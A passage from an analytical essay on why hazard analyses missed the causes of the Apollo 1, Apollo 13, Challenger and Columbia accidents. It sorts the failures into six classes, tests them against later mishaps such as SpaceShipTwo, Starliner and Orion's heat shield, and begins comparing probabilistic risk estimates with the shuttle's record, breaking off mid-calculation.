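A formal risk estimate had already included debris. After the Challenger accident, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford University chose to study the shuttle's tiles because she expected NASA to concentrate on the O-rings and wanted to find the cause of the next accident, according to Stanford News. She and her student Paul Fischbeck gave NASA their report in December 1990 and published the method in 1994 as *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*.

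They divided the orbiter's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for each: that debris or a poor bond would make a tile come off, that neighbouring tiles would then come off, that hot gas would burn through the gap, and that the burn-through would disable a critical system. If these chances were, to use invented numbers, 1 in 100, 1 in 10, 1 in 5 and 1 in 2, multiplying them would give a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the orbiter through that zone. Adding the risks for every zone gives the total risk from the tiles.

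According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's summary of the results, the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure was about one in 1,000 per flight, and debris accounted for about 40 per cent of that risk. About 15 per cent of the tile area carried 85 per cent of the risk, so a patch of tile there carried, on average, about 32 times as much risk as a patch of the same size elsewhere.

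That ranking was the study's most useful result, because NASA could use it to decide where to inspect and protect first. Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003) reports that managers at Kennedy carried out special tests on certain zones of tiles. NASA later wrote to the researchers praising the work, but the board judged that the agency had not made full use of it.

The model included the right kind of event, debris hitting the heat shield, and the right consequence, hot gas burning through to something vital. But it covered only the tiles, so it could not produce a probability for a hole in an RCC panel. Extending it to the leading edge would have required an estimate of how likely foam was to break a panel, and no suitable test data existed.

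### What the board concluded about safety work

Safety staff attended meetings of the Debris Assessment Team and the Mission Management Team, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered them passive. When asked during the flight about pictures, O'Connor deferred to the shuttle's managers. The board attributed this partly to the fact that the programme funded the safety offices that were supposed to check it. One safety manager in Houston also reviewed his own work because he held overlapping roles for the centre, the programme and headquarters.

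NASA analyzed trends poorly. Its problem-reporting database included foam strikes only if managers had declared them in-flight anomalies, so anyone searching it would have undercounted the strikes. The foam loss on STS-112 was missing because managers had not declared it an in-flight anomaly.

The way hazard analysis was divided worked particularly badly for foam. Boeing by then analysed only subsystems, and the Integration Office handled every part of the shuttle except the orbiter. Foam came off the tank project's hardware and hit the orbiter project's. The board called Hazard Report 37 "ineffectual as a decision aid" and recommended an independent engineering authority to be responsible for the hazard reports, grant waivers and decide what counted as an anomaly.

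Independence might have helped, but O'Connor's experience shows its limits. He openly questioned the case for flying STS-113, but the result was only a different label for the foam risk. To stop the flight, he would have needed evidence about what foam could do to the orbiter, which NASA had not collected.

### The four questions for Columbia

NASA had identified the hazard in Hazard Report 37, but its staff described the damage as shallow and repairable, so the formal analysis understated the consequence. Austin knew that the danger was greater. When Ham asked on 22 January whether foam was too light to cause dangerous damage, he replied "NO" and listed the RCC panels among the most critical areas. His e-mail, sent during the flight, was the only clear correction to that analysis.

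Knowledge of how foam could destroy an orbiter was incomplete. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had described how a debris hit on a tile could destroy one, and Calvin Schomburg, the tile expert managers relied on, thought damage at some 200 to 400 of the 23,000 tile locations on the underside could be enough. But he was not an expert on RCC, and before the accident nobody had measured what a large piece of foam would do to an RCC panel.

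Managers relied mainly on 112 flights without a loss from foam. They also trusted the toughness of RCC and, during the flight, Crater's tendency to overestimate damage.

All three assumptions were based on less severe conditions than those of STS-107. Earlier flights had returned safely after small pieces of foam hit the orbiter, and after a few large pieces hit tiles or missed the orbiter. The RCC tests had used light pieces of ice, and Crater's margin of safety was based on fragments small enough to fit in a matchbox.

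## Which classes of failure escaped the analysis?

Of the four accidents, only Apollo 1 was caused by a hazard that no formal document mentioned. For Apollo 13, Challenger and Columbia, analysts had written the hazard down in some form, and the failure was in what they wrote about it or in what managers did next. The table gives the answers to the four questions for each accident.

| Accident | Was the hazard in a formal document? | Who knew the mechanism? | What did managers rely on? | How did that fail? |
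|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1, 1967 | No | Researchers on cabin fires, and safety engineers who had seen oxygen fires | A belief that the cabin held no source of ignition | Faulty wiring probably arced beside flammable material |
| Apollo 13, 1970 | Partly: a tank rupture, but not a fire inside a tank | Several organisations, each of which knew a part | The second tank, a low rupture rate and the heater switches | The switches welded shut at 65 volts, and the rupture of one tank disabled the other |
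| Challenger, 1986 | Yes, with the correct worst effect | Engineers at Marshall and Thiokol | The second O-ring, a calculated erosion limit and 24 earlier flights | Cold slowed both rings, and every earlier launch had been warmer |
| Columbia, 2003 | Yes, but as shallow, repairable damage | Tile experts, in part; nobody had tested foam on a wing panel | 112 earlier flights, the toughness of the panels and the Crater damage formula | Earlier strikes and tests had involved smaller or lighter debris, or had hit tiles |

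### Six classes

The answers point to six kinds of failure, and one accident can involve several of them.

In a boundary gap, analysts leave the harmful activity or configuration out of the analysis. The Apollo 1 ground test is the clearest case, because Kennedy's safety office never reviewed the final procedure and no hazard document covered a fire in a sealed cabin on the pad. Columbia's wing panels are a borderline case, because Hazard Report 37 covered debris damage to the heat shield, including the panels, but almost all the work behind it dealt with tiles.

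An unexamined change occurs when engineers alter a design, a procedure or a use and nobody redoes the analysis. Apollo 13's heaters are a clear example. North American raised the ground supply to 65 volts, but the switches kept their 30-volt rating. Engineers also changed the Apollo 1 test when they decided in November 1966 to run it with the hatch closed. A fresh review probably would not have caught the danger, though, because the reviewers would have applied the same criteria, under which a cabin full of oxygen did not count as hazardous.

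Apollo 13 is also the clearest example of false redundancy, in which people count on a backup that the same event can disable. The two oxygen tanks shared a shelf and some of their plumbing. Challenger's second O-ring is harder to classify, because NASA had formally stopped counting it as a backup in 1982. The written analysis was right, but managers went on trusting the ring. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that this overconfidence contributed to the decision to launch. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) argues more broadly that regulators' reasoning about redundancy contains ambiguities, which make their predictions of what a backup will achieve imperfect.

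Sometimes analysts identify a hazard but understate its consequences. Columbia's foam is a clear case, since NASA's paperwork treated foam loss as a repair problem. Analysts made a similar mistake in the 1968 summary for Apollo 13, where they accepted a tank rupture as tolerable. They did so because they trusted the second tank, so it is debatable whether understated consequences should be a separate class.

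Acceptance by precedent means treating earlier anomalies that did no serious harm as evidence of safety. Both shuttle accidents are clear cases. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the engineers' body of experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold each larger deviation. Apollo 1 is a borderline case because people drew confidence from chamber tests in which the cabin had spent hours full of pressurised oxygen without any anomaly.

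The last class is the unheeded finding, where analysts or engineers have a warning and it does not change the decision. Thiokol's recommendation against launching Challenger was a very clear warning. Columbia's engineers had a weaker one. They wanted photographs because they did not know how bad the damage was, so managers ignored an open question more than a finding. The board also found no paper trail of growing worry about foam like the one the booster engineers had left before Challenger.

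None of the accidents fits a single class. On Apollo 13, the unexamined change and the false redundancy were both necessary to the outcome. A switch able to interrupt the current at 65 volts would probably have prevented the fire, and a properly separated second tank would have kept the crew supplied after the fire. On Columbia, precedent helped keep the consequence understated, because every orbiter that returned with damaged tiles seemed to confirm that foam strikes were only a maintenance problem. Apollo 1 also involved an unheeded finding to a small extent, since published warnings about oxygen fires never reached the people planning the test.

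Better analysis would have helped with some of these classes more than others. A wider search can find hazards outside the analysis's original boundary, and a rule that every change reopens the analysis can catch unexamined changes. A check for shared causes can show that a backup would fail along with the system it backs up. Correcting an understated consequence may take an experiment, such as firing foam at a wing panel. More analysis would change little where managers already have the finding and fly anyway.

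### How much did people already know?

Somebody understood most of the physics behind each accident before it happened. The evidence is strongest for Apollo 1. Besides the published warnings, there had been fires in Apollo's own equipment. A NASA Flight Safety Office collection of lessons from past programmes lists one during a test of the environmental control system in April 1966, nine months before the astronauts died.

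It is nearly as strong for Challenger. Thiokol had measured how slowly cold rubber sprang back, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board points out that the engineers had no test data on how cold affected O-ring erosion. The role of a tight fit also became clear only in tests after the accident. Thiokol's engineers knew enough to justify a delay, but not enough to predict that this joint would fail.

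Columbia is a weaker case because NASA did not yet have the fact it needed. Everyone involved knew that hot gas entering the wing would be fatal, but nobody had shown that foam could open a hole in a wing panel. NASA could easily have found out by firing foam at a spare panel with a gas gun.

The hidden damage in Apollo 13's oxygen tank is the hardest test of the claim. Engineers knew that a spark near combustible material in oxygen was dangerous, and the switches had a rated limit on what they could safely interrupt. But nobody knew that the insulation in this tank was cracked, because the damage was out of sight and the filling test 12 days before launch could not reveal it. Investigators had to infer the damage from tests on similar equipment because the tank never returned to Earth.

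The damage to Apollo 13's oxygen tank followed from a mismatch between the 65-volt requirement and the rating of the tank's switches. Anyone who compared the two on paper could have found the mismatch at any time in five years, without opening a tank. But an analyst working only from drawings could not have known about the damage itself, because by the end of March 1970 the tank on the launch pad no longer matched its design.

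"Somebody knew" is an easy standard to meet in a programme with thousands of engineers. A stricter standard is whether a single person could have worked out the mechanism from the information they had. Thiokol's engineers worked it out before Challenger. Someone at Beech could have done so for the switches, since the company held both documents. For Apollo 1, an engineer would have had to connect the research on cabin atmospheres with the test schedule at Kennedy, and nobody's job required it.

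### Could any analysis have been enough?

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, thought that for some technologies the answer is no. He developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Normal Accidents* (1999) describes a system as interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. A system is tightly coupled if its processes run quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so that a disturbance spreads before anyone can isolate it.

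One of his examples is a tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, that scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to lie where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, ran past a shaft seal into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The designers had not intended any connection between the bottom of the hull and the air in the engine room.

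In a system with both properties, Perrow argues, small faults will eventually combine into an accident that nobody could have foreseen. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, not because they are frequent. Adding safety devices doesn't solve the problem, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. On one of NASA's uncrewed Ranger probes, a testing circuit intended as a safety device shorted and had drained the power supply by the time the probe reached the Moon.

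Perrow classes space missions, like nuclear plants, as complex and tightly coupled, but he does not regard all four accidents as inevitable. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, he reserves the term "normal accident" for cases where everyone tries very hard to be safe and two or more failures still interact unexpectedly. He excludes Challenger, which he blames on managers using their power over engineers who objected.

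Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) gives the Apollo 1 fire as an example of a "calculated risk", because people had reportedly considered a fire possible and accepted the chance. The record does not support this, since it contains no assessment of the risk of fire during the test.

Apollo 13 comes much closer to a normal accident. A loose fitting led to an improvised way of emptying the tank. This procedure depended on a switch that had never mattered before, and when the switch failed, wires that nobody could see were damaged. During the emergency, the crew also didn't know basic facts, such as that two oxygen valves had closed. But Perrow's stronger claim, that such accidents cannot be prevented, does not fit, because comparing two documents would have prevented this one.

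The rescue also fits the theory poorly. According to Perrow, a tightly coupled system leaves little room for improvised substitutes, yet the crew used one spacecraft in place of the other and built an adapter from materials on board. The three astronauts survived because the two spacecraft, unlike the two oxygen tanks, were not tightly coupled.

John Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, offers a different reason why some accidents are unavoidable. What he calls epistemic accidents happen because an engineering assumption turns out to be false even though people had good reasons to believe it. His main case is the 1988 accident in which an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet and a flight attendant died.

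Boeing had fitted the fuselage with straps that were supposed to confine any tear to a small area, and it had tested the design in two ways:

- It pressurised and depressurised a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number planned for an aircraft's life, and found no major cracks.
- It drove 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, because engineers expected the largest ruptures to come from broken engine blades.

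The straps worked in the test, but the test section was new, well bonded and dry, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, poorly bonded and flew in salt air. Tiny cracks along a line of its rivets joined into one long crack, and the straps did not stop it.

Downer argues that engineers have to decide which conditions matter before they can design a test. If they are wrong about that, the test will pass anyway. He extends this argument in *Rational Accidents* to complex technologies in general, where errors can survive even rigorous assessment because tests and models have limits. He expects the resulting accidents to be more likely in highly innovative systems. Unlike the accidents Perrow attributes to unlucky combinations of failures, they are also likely to recur until someone discovers the false assumption.

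NASA tested Columbia's tiles only with small debris because people believed that large debris could not hit the orbiter. As in the Aloha case, the tests could not correct the belief they were based on. Unlike in the Aloha case, though, later evidence contradicted the belief, which may have been reasonable in 1981 but was no longer well founded after a large piece of foam gouged Columbia's tiles in 1992.

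The other three accidents fit Downer's definition badly. Challenger's joint opened under pressure in a 1977 test, which contradicted the theory behind its design. Apollo 1's cabin had known wiring defects, so the belief that it held no ignition source was poorly supported even then. Apollo 13's switches had never had to open under the 65-volt load, and a simple test would have exposed them. Downer explains well how a test programme can give false reassurance, but reasonable tests could have found the errors behind all four accidents.

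Nancy Leveson and her colleagues reject Perrow's pessimism for another reason. They accept that complexity and tight coupling raise risk, but argue that engineers choose these properties when they design each system, so a whole industry doesn't have them by nature. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft well apart. They also argue that Perrow's chart predicts accident rates poorly, since commercial aircraft are in its most dangerous corner but have a remarkably low accident rate.

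Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also argue that Perrow considered too few remedies. He is right that redundancy adds complexity, but engineers can instead replace a dangerous material, separate parts or use interlocks, which block unsafe actions. They concede that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but argue that engineers can still prevent whole classes of accident. For example, a ship's designer can provide lifeboats without foreseeing every way the ship might sink.

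The two Apollo accidents support this argument. When NASA replaced pure oxygen with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen for ground tests, it reduced the danger from every possible spark, including those no analyst had thought of. On Apollo 13, the lunar module served as a lifeboat in an accident that nobody had predicted.

But simplicity isn't always safe. Pure oxygen was the simpler choice for the cabin, and it removed one hazard but made another worse. Leveson and her colleagues acknowledge that design involves such trade-offs, and that simpler designs are often less efficient.

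Their argument fits foam less well. Dulac and colleagues themselves write that engineers still did not fully understand foam loss after two decades and that every attempt to fix it had failed. Removing a hazard is good advice only when somebody knows how to do it. In the shuttle accidents, the larger difficulty was persuading managers that the hazard was serious enough to stop flying. Better design control would therefore have had to include control over the people who decided to launch, which Leveson's approach does aim to provide.

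Of the three positions, Leveson's fits the four accidents best. Each accident had at least one practical remedy available beforehand: a different cabin gas for Apollo 1, a different switch for Apollo 13, a warmer launch day for Challenger and a test on a wing panel for Columbia. That does not refute Perrow or Downer, because their claim concerns what happens to a technology over many years of use. As an invented example, suppose a programme has 4,000 serious hazards and its staff handle 99.9 per cent of them correctly, leaving four. If all four cause accidents, investigators will find each time that ordinary care could have prevented the accident, even though the programme was always likely to have one.

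### Hindsight and the accidents that did not happen

The people who received the warnings did not know, as investigators do, which ones would come true. Vaughan, in *NASA Cultures*, warns against "the luxuries of retrospection" and describes three ways signs of danger looked harmless at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by flights with little or none. Others seemed too unusual to matter. After the exceptionally cold nights before the January 1985 launch, engineers thought such weather was unlikely to return. The rest had become routine, as tile damage had before the shuttle ever flew, when NASA budgeted for replacing tiles.

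False alarms add to the difficulty. Perrow observes that warnings always outnumber accidents. He reports that American nuclear plants sent their regulator some 2,000 reports of significant events every year, which it had no reasonable system for analysing. The shuttle had anomalies on every mission. NASA stopped flying because of some of them, including cracked balls in a strut assembly, at times for months. So its staff could act on a warning, but O-rings and foam looked minor beside problems that could more obviously lead to disaster.

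One way to correct for hindsight is to ask whether a warning stood out in the record before anyone knew the outcome. Challenger's record passes this test, because the joint had the highest criticality grade, a launch constraint applied to the related nozzle joint, and the contractor's engineers advised against that particular launch. Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette still goes too far, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out, because it implies that the managers knew they were risking death with each launch.

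The warnings before the other accidents were weaker. Roth's 1964 survey was about the choice of atmosphere, not a particular test. Only someone who knew when the switches should have opened could have seen what the temperature reading on Apollo 13's tank meant. The written record on foam was long, but much of it was reassuring. It would be unfair to judge the people involved as if they had received Boisjoly's warning.

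Accident reports also reflect what their investigators were looking for. According to the introduction to *NASA Cultures*, the historian Brown found that the Apollo 1 report treated poor engineering practice as the only cause, while the Challenger report added management failings and the Columbia report gave technical and social causes equal importance. These differences between the reports may explain some of the differences between the accidents in the table, such as why the Apollo 1 entries concern wiring and procedures while Columbia's concern what managers believed.

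Vaughan largely wrote the chapter in which the Columbia board compared the two shuttle losses, so the board's agreement with her account of Challenger is not independent support for it. The record is disputed even for Challenger, the best documented of the four accidents. Vaughan reports that she found mistakes in the documents, and that these turned her analysis against the explanation most people then accepted.

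All of the evidence comes from four cases in which hazard analysis failed, and cases in which it worked do not produce accident reports. Leveson and colleagues criticise researchers who study only organisations with good safety records, because cases chosen by their outcome cannot show which practices produced that outcome. The same objection applies to studying only disasters. Most of the practices found before Challenger and Columbia, such as waivers and written arguments for keeping a part, were also in use before more than 100 shuttle flights that returned safely.

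The accidents that analysis prevented are hard to count. Apollo 16 landed safely after NASA changed the parachute links and propellant load, but it might have done so without those changes. The shuttle's files listed thousands of hazards and critical items that never destroyed a vehicle, and for most of them nobody can tell whether a control worked or the conditions for a failure never arose. The four accidents can therefore show that each of the six classes exists, but not how often failures of each class escape analysis or which class is the most common.

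## Do later mishaps in crewed spaceflight fit the same classes?

The six classes came from four accidents, so it is no surprise that they describe those accidents well. A fairer test is to apply them to later cases:

- the loss of the private spaceplane SpaceShipTwo in 2014
- a water leak that flooded a spacewalker's helmet in 2013
- the thruster failures on Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024
- the damage to the heat shield of NASA's Orion capsule on the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022

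Only the first of these killed anyone. The classes are broad enough that almost any mishap can be forced into one, so the details of a case that fit badly are more informative than those that fit well.

### SpaceShipTwo and its feather

Scaled Composites was developing SpaceShipTwo to carry Virgin Galactic's passengers on short flights into space. A carrier aircraft released it at about 46,400 feet, and its rocket drove it almost straight up. For the return, the crew could swing the tail booms upwards by 60 degrees. This position, called the feather, steadied the craft and increased its drag. Actuators moved the booms, and locks held them down the rest of the time.

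According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo*, near the speed of sound the actuators could not hold the feather down without the locks. The copilot was therefore supposed to release the locks at 1.4 times the speed of sound (Mach 1.4), well past the dangerous speeds. Releasing them during the climb was a precaution against a jammed lock, which would have left the crew to re-enter with the feather down.

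On 31 October 2014, the copilot released the locks just after Mach 0.8. The loads on the tail forced the feather up, and the craft broke apart about 13 seconds after leaving the carrier aircraft. The copilot died and the pilot was seriously injured.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Scaled's failure to consider, and protect against, a single human error that could destroy the vehicle, though some headlines blamed pilot error. The copilot was working under time pressure, with vibration and loads he had not felt recently. He had long flight-test experience and had released the locks at the right speed in many simulations, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Hits Design of SpaceShipTwo in Crash Report* (2015).

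Scaled's developers had worried mostly about a crew unlocking the feather too late. According to Air & Space's *SpaceShipTwo Crash Was Due to Pilot Error*, they knew that unlocking it too early could also be catastrophic but had no warning system to prevent it. The only documented discussion with the two pilots about the loads from early unlocking took place more than three years before the accident.

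The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required a hazard analysis that covered software and human error. It granted Scaled's test permit and renewed it once before noticing that the company's analysis did not meet this requirement. The FAA then waived the requirement because Scaled's application listed measures to reduce the risk, but it did not check that Scaled was carrying them out, according to the NTSB press release on SpaceRef. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceShipTwo mishap due to pilot error and company training oversight* (2015) reports that FAA managers had also blocked staff questions that did not directly concern public safety.

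This is a boundary gap, because the analysis left out the kind of event that caused the accident. It differs from Apollo 1, where nobody with the authority to object had reviewed the test. Scaled's engineers had studied this control in this phase of flight, but only for errors in one direction.

The FAA's waiver is harder to classify. It resembles an unheeded finding, since officials knew that the analysis was incomplete. But a shuttle waiver allowed NASA to fly with a documented hazard, whereas the FAA's waiver excused Scaled from looking for an entire category of hazards.

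### Water in a helmet

On 16 July 2013, about 44 minutes into a spacewalk outside the International Space Station, water began to fill the helmet of the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano. He had to find his way back to the airlock almost blind. Water had also appeared in his helmet a week earlier, at the end of his previous spacewalk.

After the first leak, astronauts and engineers assumed the water had come from the drink bag inside the suit. They replaced the bag, did not investigate other causes and went ahead with the next spacewalk on schedule. The real source was the suit's cooling system, according to NASA's *ISS EVA 23 Lessons Learned*. Contamination had blocked small holes in the device that separates water from the suit's circulating gas, and water spilled into the ventilation loop.

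Two beliefs made the drink bag a convincing explanation for the first leak. One was that the bags often leaked, which people regarded as a nuisance and not a danger. NASA's investigation board found this belief false, Universe Today reports. The other was that water from the suit's own system couldn't reach the helmet, because in ground tests it stalled the fan and shut the suit down first. In weightlessness, water can creep around the fan and keep going. According to CBS News' *NASA vows to correct problems that led to dangerous EVA leak*, the board concluded that nobody in the spacewalk team had challenged the drink-bag explanation, and that doing so would probably have prevented the second leak.

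The assumption also affected the emergency. Parmitano told controllers three times that the water did not seem to be coming from the bag, but in between he said that the bag was his only guess. The board thought he might have softened his view after talking to the controllers.

This resembles acceptance by precedent, since people took a small leak as normal because they thought small leaks had always happened. But the history of leaking drink bags was largely imaginary, so checking the records would have weakened the case for the second spacewalk. The shuttle's foam and O-ring damage were real and well documented, and the records on foam had strengthened the case for flying.

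The understated consequence class fits better, because the team saw the water and misjudged how bad it could get. Downer's idea of an epistemic accident also applies in part. The ground tests gave engineers good reason to believe something false, and repeating the tests in normal gravity could not have corrected the belief. But the mistake is harder to excuse because the team could have discovered it by investigating the water in the week between the spacewalks, and did not.

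### Starliner's thrusters

After the shuttle retired, NASA paid Boeing and SpaceX to develop separate capsules for carrying crews to the space station. Boeing's Starliner launched with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024. It had trouble with its propulsion system on every earlier attempt, as this table, based on the account by the news site NASASpaceflight (2026), shows:

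| Attempt | Date | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First uncrewed flight | December 2019 | A clock error caused excessive firing, and ten thrusters failed |
| Second uncrewed flight, on the launch pad | August 2021 | 13 of 24 oxidiser valves stuck closed, and Boeing replaced the service module |
| Second uncrewed flight | May 2022 | Three thrusters failed |
| Crewed flight | June 2024 | Five thrusters failed near the station |

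On the crewed flight, the failures left Starliner unable to move forwards and with poor control of its direction. Controllers and crew recovered four of the five thrusters and docked. NASA decided not to bring the astronauts home in Starliner, and they returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. Starliner landed empty in September 2024, and on the way down a thruster on the crew capsule failed, leaving only one to control that axis. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, investigators said losing that one too would have killed a crew.

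Tests before the first of these flights, in 2019, showed that the thrusters might run in hotter conditions than they were qualified for. The investigators wrote that NASA accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". SpaceQ (2026) reports that the most probable direct causes of the five failures were oxidiser vaporising and Teflon valve parts deforming until they restricted the flow.

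NASA published the investigation in February 2026. Its three root causes were all organisational:

- NASA took a hands-off approach to the contract, which left it without enough knowledge of the vehicle.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, so the thrusters operated outside their qualified range.
- NASA's programme wanted two successful providers and accepted more risk to get them.

Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The same reversal had occurred before Challenger's launch and during Columbia's last flight. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, wrote that the investigations after the two uncrewed flights often stopped at the direct cause or accepted an anomaly as unexplained, and that some diagnoses were wrong.

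NASA did not declare a mishap at the time of Starliner's crewed flight test, partly because of concern for the programme's reputation. In 2026 it classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. A mishap qualifies if it costs at least $2 million, destroys a crewed craft or makes a craft depart unexpectedly from controlled flight. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Isaacman put the cost at about 100 times the $2 million threshold and said he was not comparing the flight to Challenger or Columbia.

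The outside Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel thought that applying the label early would have made it much clearer who should decide how the crew came home. In September 2026 NASA was planning another uncrewed Starliner test for December or January, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026), and no crew will fly on the spacecraft before 2028.

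Three classes fit well. NASA understated the consequence of the thermal problem, did not act adequately on test results it had, and flew a crew after two flights on which thrusters had failed without causing a loss. The failures also resemble false redundancy, because thrusters that could back each other up had the same design and were exposed to the same heat.

Another of the investigators' findings fits none of the classes neatly. Starliner's design had never met the requirement that it be able to leave orbit after any two failures, and nobody noticed until shortly before the crewed launch. Nothing had changed, and the requirement was in writing. False redundancy is the closest class, but here part of the backup was missing from the start.

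### Orion's heat shield

Orion is the capsule for Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. Its heat shield is made of Avcoat, a resin that breaks down as it heats, leaving a charred layer and giving off gas that carries heat away. On Artemis I in 2022, the char cracked and came away in pieces at more than 100 places, though engineers had expected it to wear off gradually. Some of the bolts that join the capsule to its service module also melted and eroded unexpectedly, according to *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), an audit by the agency's inspector general.

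The capsule landed safely, and officials said a crew would have been unharmed, as Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry* reports. The shuttle programme had treated safe landings as a reason to accept foam strikes, but this time NASA investigated the damage and took two years to find the cause. Engineers examined samples of the recovered shield, measured how easily gas passed through the material and reproduced the damage in arc jets, which blast a sample with extremely hot gas. An independent team reviewed the analysis.

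In December 2024 NASA announced that the heat shield material was not porous enough, so gas had become trapped inside it and cracked the char. The more permeable parts of the shield had not lost char in this way, which supported the explanation, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*.

For Apollo and for Orion's first test flight in 2014, workers injected the heat shield's Avcoat by hand into a honeycomb, cell by cell. For Artemis I, NASA instead used 186 moulded blocks, which were easier to make and inspect but turned out to be less permeable, according to *Artemisa II* (Marín, 2026).

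NASA kept the heat shield for the crewed Artemis II flight rather than redesigning it, and chose a gentler path through the atmosphere, meant to cut the time at high temperature from 20 minutes to 13. It also modified the bolts slightly and added thermal protection around them. In the terms of the shuttle's hazard reports, the hazard was controlled but not eliminated, because the shield material could still trap gas.

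Artemis II returned from the Moon on 10 April 2026 with four astronauts. In October NASA reported that its heat shield had lost char in nine areas, compared with 103 on Artemis I. The two shields were nearly identical but Artemis II flew a gentler path, so the improvement is good evidence for the trapped-gas explanation. One flight is still little evidence of how the same shield would behave on a harsher path. The decision to fly the crew also has to be justified by the tests done beforehand, because a safe landing alone is the kind of evidence that misled the shuttle's managers.

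The closest class is unexamined change, but it fits only loosely. NASA knew it had changed the shield's construction but wrongly predicted how the new blocks would behave, which is nearer to Downer's account of a reasonable but false assumption. The uncrewed flight exposed the error before anyone's life depended on the shield. Starliner's uncrewed flights also exposed a problem, but NASA put a crew aboard before it understood the problem.

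### Is a seventh class needed?

A separate class for operator errors that nobody analysed, like the one in the SpaceShipTwo accident, would add little, because the remedy is a wider search, as for any boundary gap. It would also draw attention to the copilot, when the NTSB mainly criticised a design and an analysis that allowed one mistake to be fatal.

Wrong diagnosis is a stronger candidate. After the first helmet leak, people noticed the anomaly, accepted an explanation without testing it, and closed the matter. Apollo 13's managers did much the same when they blamed a loose fill tube. They were probably right about the tube, but they therefore had no reason to look at the heaters. Isaacman criticized the earlier Starliner investigations for the same habit.

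These cases can still go under "understated consequence", because in each of them the wrong diagnosis made a dangerous condition look mild. The six classes are therefore enough to sort all four mishaps, but the remedy for a wrong diagnosis is more specific than the class name suggests. It is to test the explanation before the next flight, as NASA did for Orion by reproducing the damage. Testing the spacesuit would also have required care, because the fan would have stalled on the ground and seemed to rule out the true cause.

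## How much of the total risk did the numerical estimates miss?

The six classes describe how hazards escaped the analysis. To measure how much of the danger those hazards made up, we can compare analysts' calculated chance of losing a crew with the chance that crews actually faced. Nobody can observe the actual chance directly, so the best evidence for it is the shuttle's record of two losses in 135 flights and the estimates that NASA made afterwards.

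Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to calculate the chance of a loss. They multiply the probabilities along each sequence of events that could end in a loss, then add the results. The 1990 study of the shuttle's tiles used this method. The probabilities come from tests, operating records or expert judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three sequences have chances of 1 in 200, 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,000. The total is 0.005 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.008, or 1 in 125. If analysts fail to list a sequence, the total is too low, and they can't detect the error from the arithmetic.

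### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA made little use of PRA before 1986. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), the agency turned away from the method because early results gave such a small probability of mission success. Officials also argued that crewed vehicles were a special case. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, Feynman quotes a NASA safety study from February 1985 that contrasts numerical probability with engineering judgement. According to the study, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0" for a crewed vehicle. Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

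Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had based his estimate on the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of the failures were on early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. With special care the rate might fall below 1 in 100, but he doubted that engineers could reach 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure on each flight.

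NASA's officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. Feynman replied that they also relied on history when they cited the success of crewed flights. If they preferred engineering judgement to statistics, they had to explain why their own engineers judged the risk to be 1,000 times higher. With a true risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA would have seen a long run of perfect flights without eroded seals.

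Estimates for the main engines varied as widely. Feynman counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that at least one more surprise would turn up in the next 250,000 seconds. Since an engine ran for about 500 seconds per flight, that meant a chance of about 1 in 500 per engine per flight, not counting the problems engineers already knew about. Engineers at Marshall estimated the total at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought one or two in 100 was reasonable. Managers again claimed 1 in 100,000. But engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, so engineers and managers were not as clearly divided as Feynman's opening figures suggest.

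### Two losses in 135 flights

The shuttle's full record provides a simple test of both figures. If every flight has the same chance *p* of a loss, and the flights are independent, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights is

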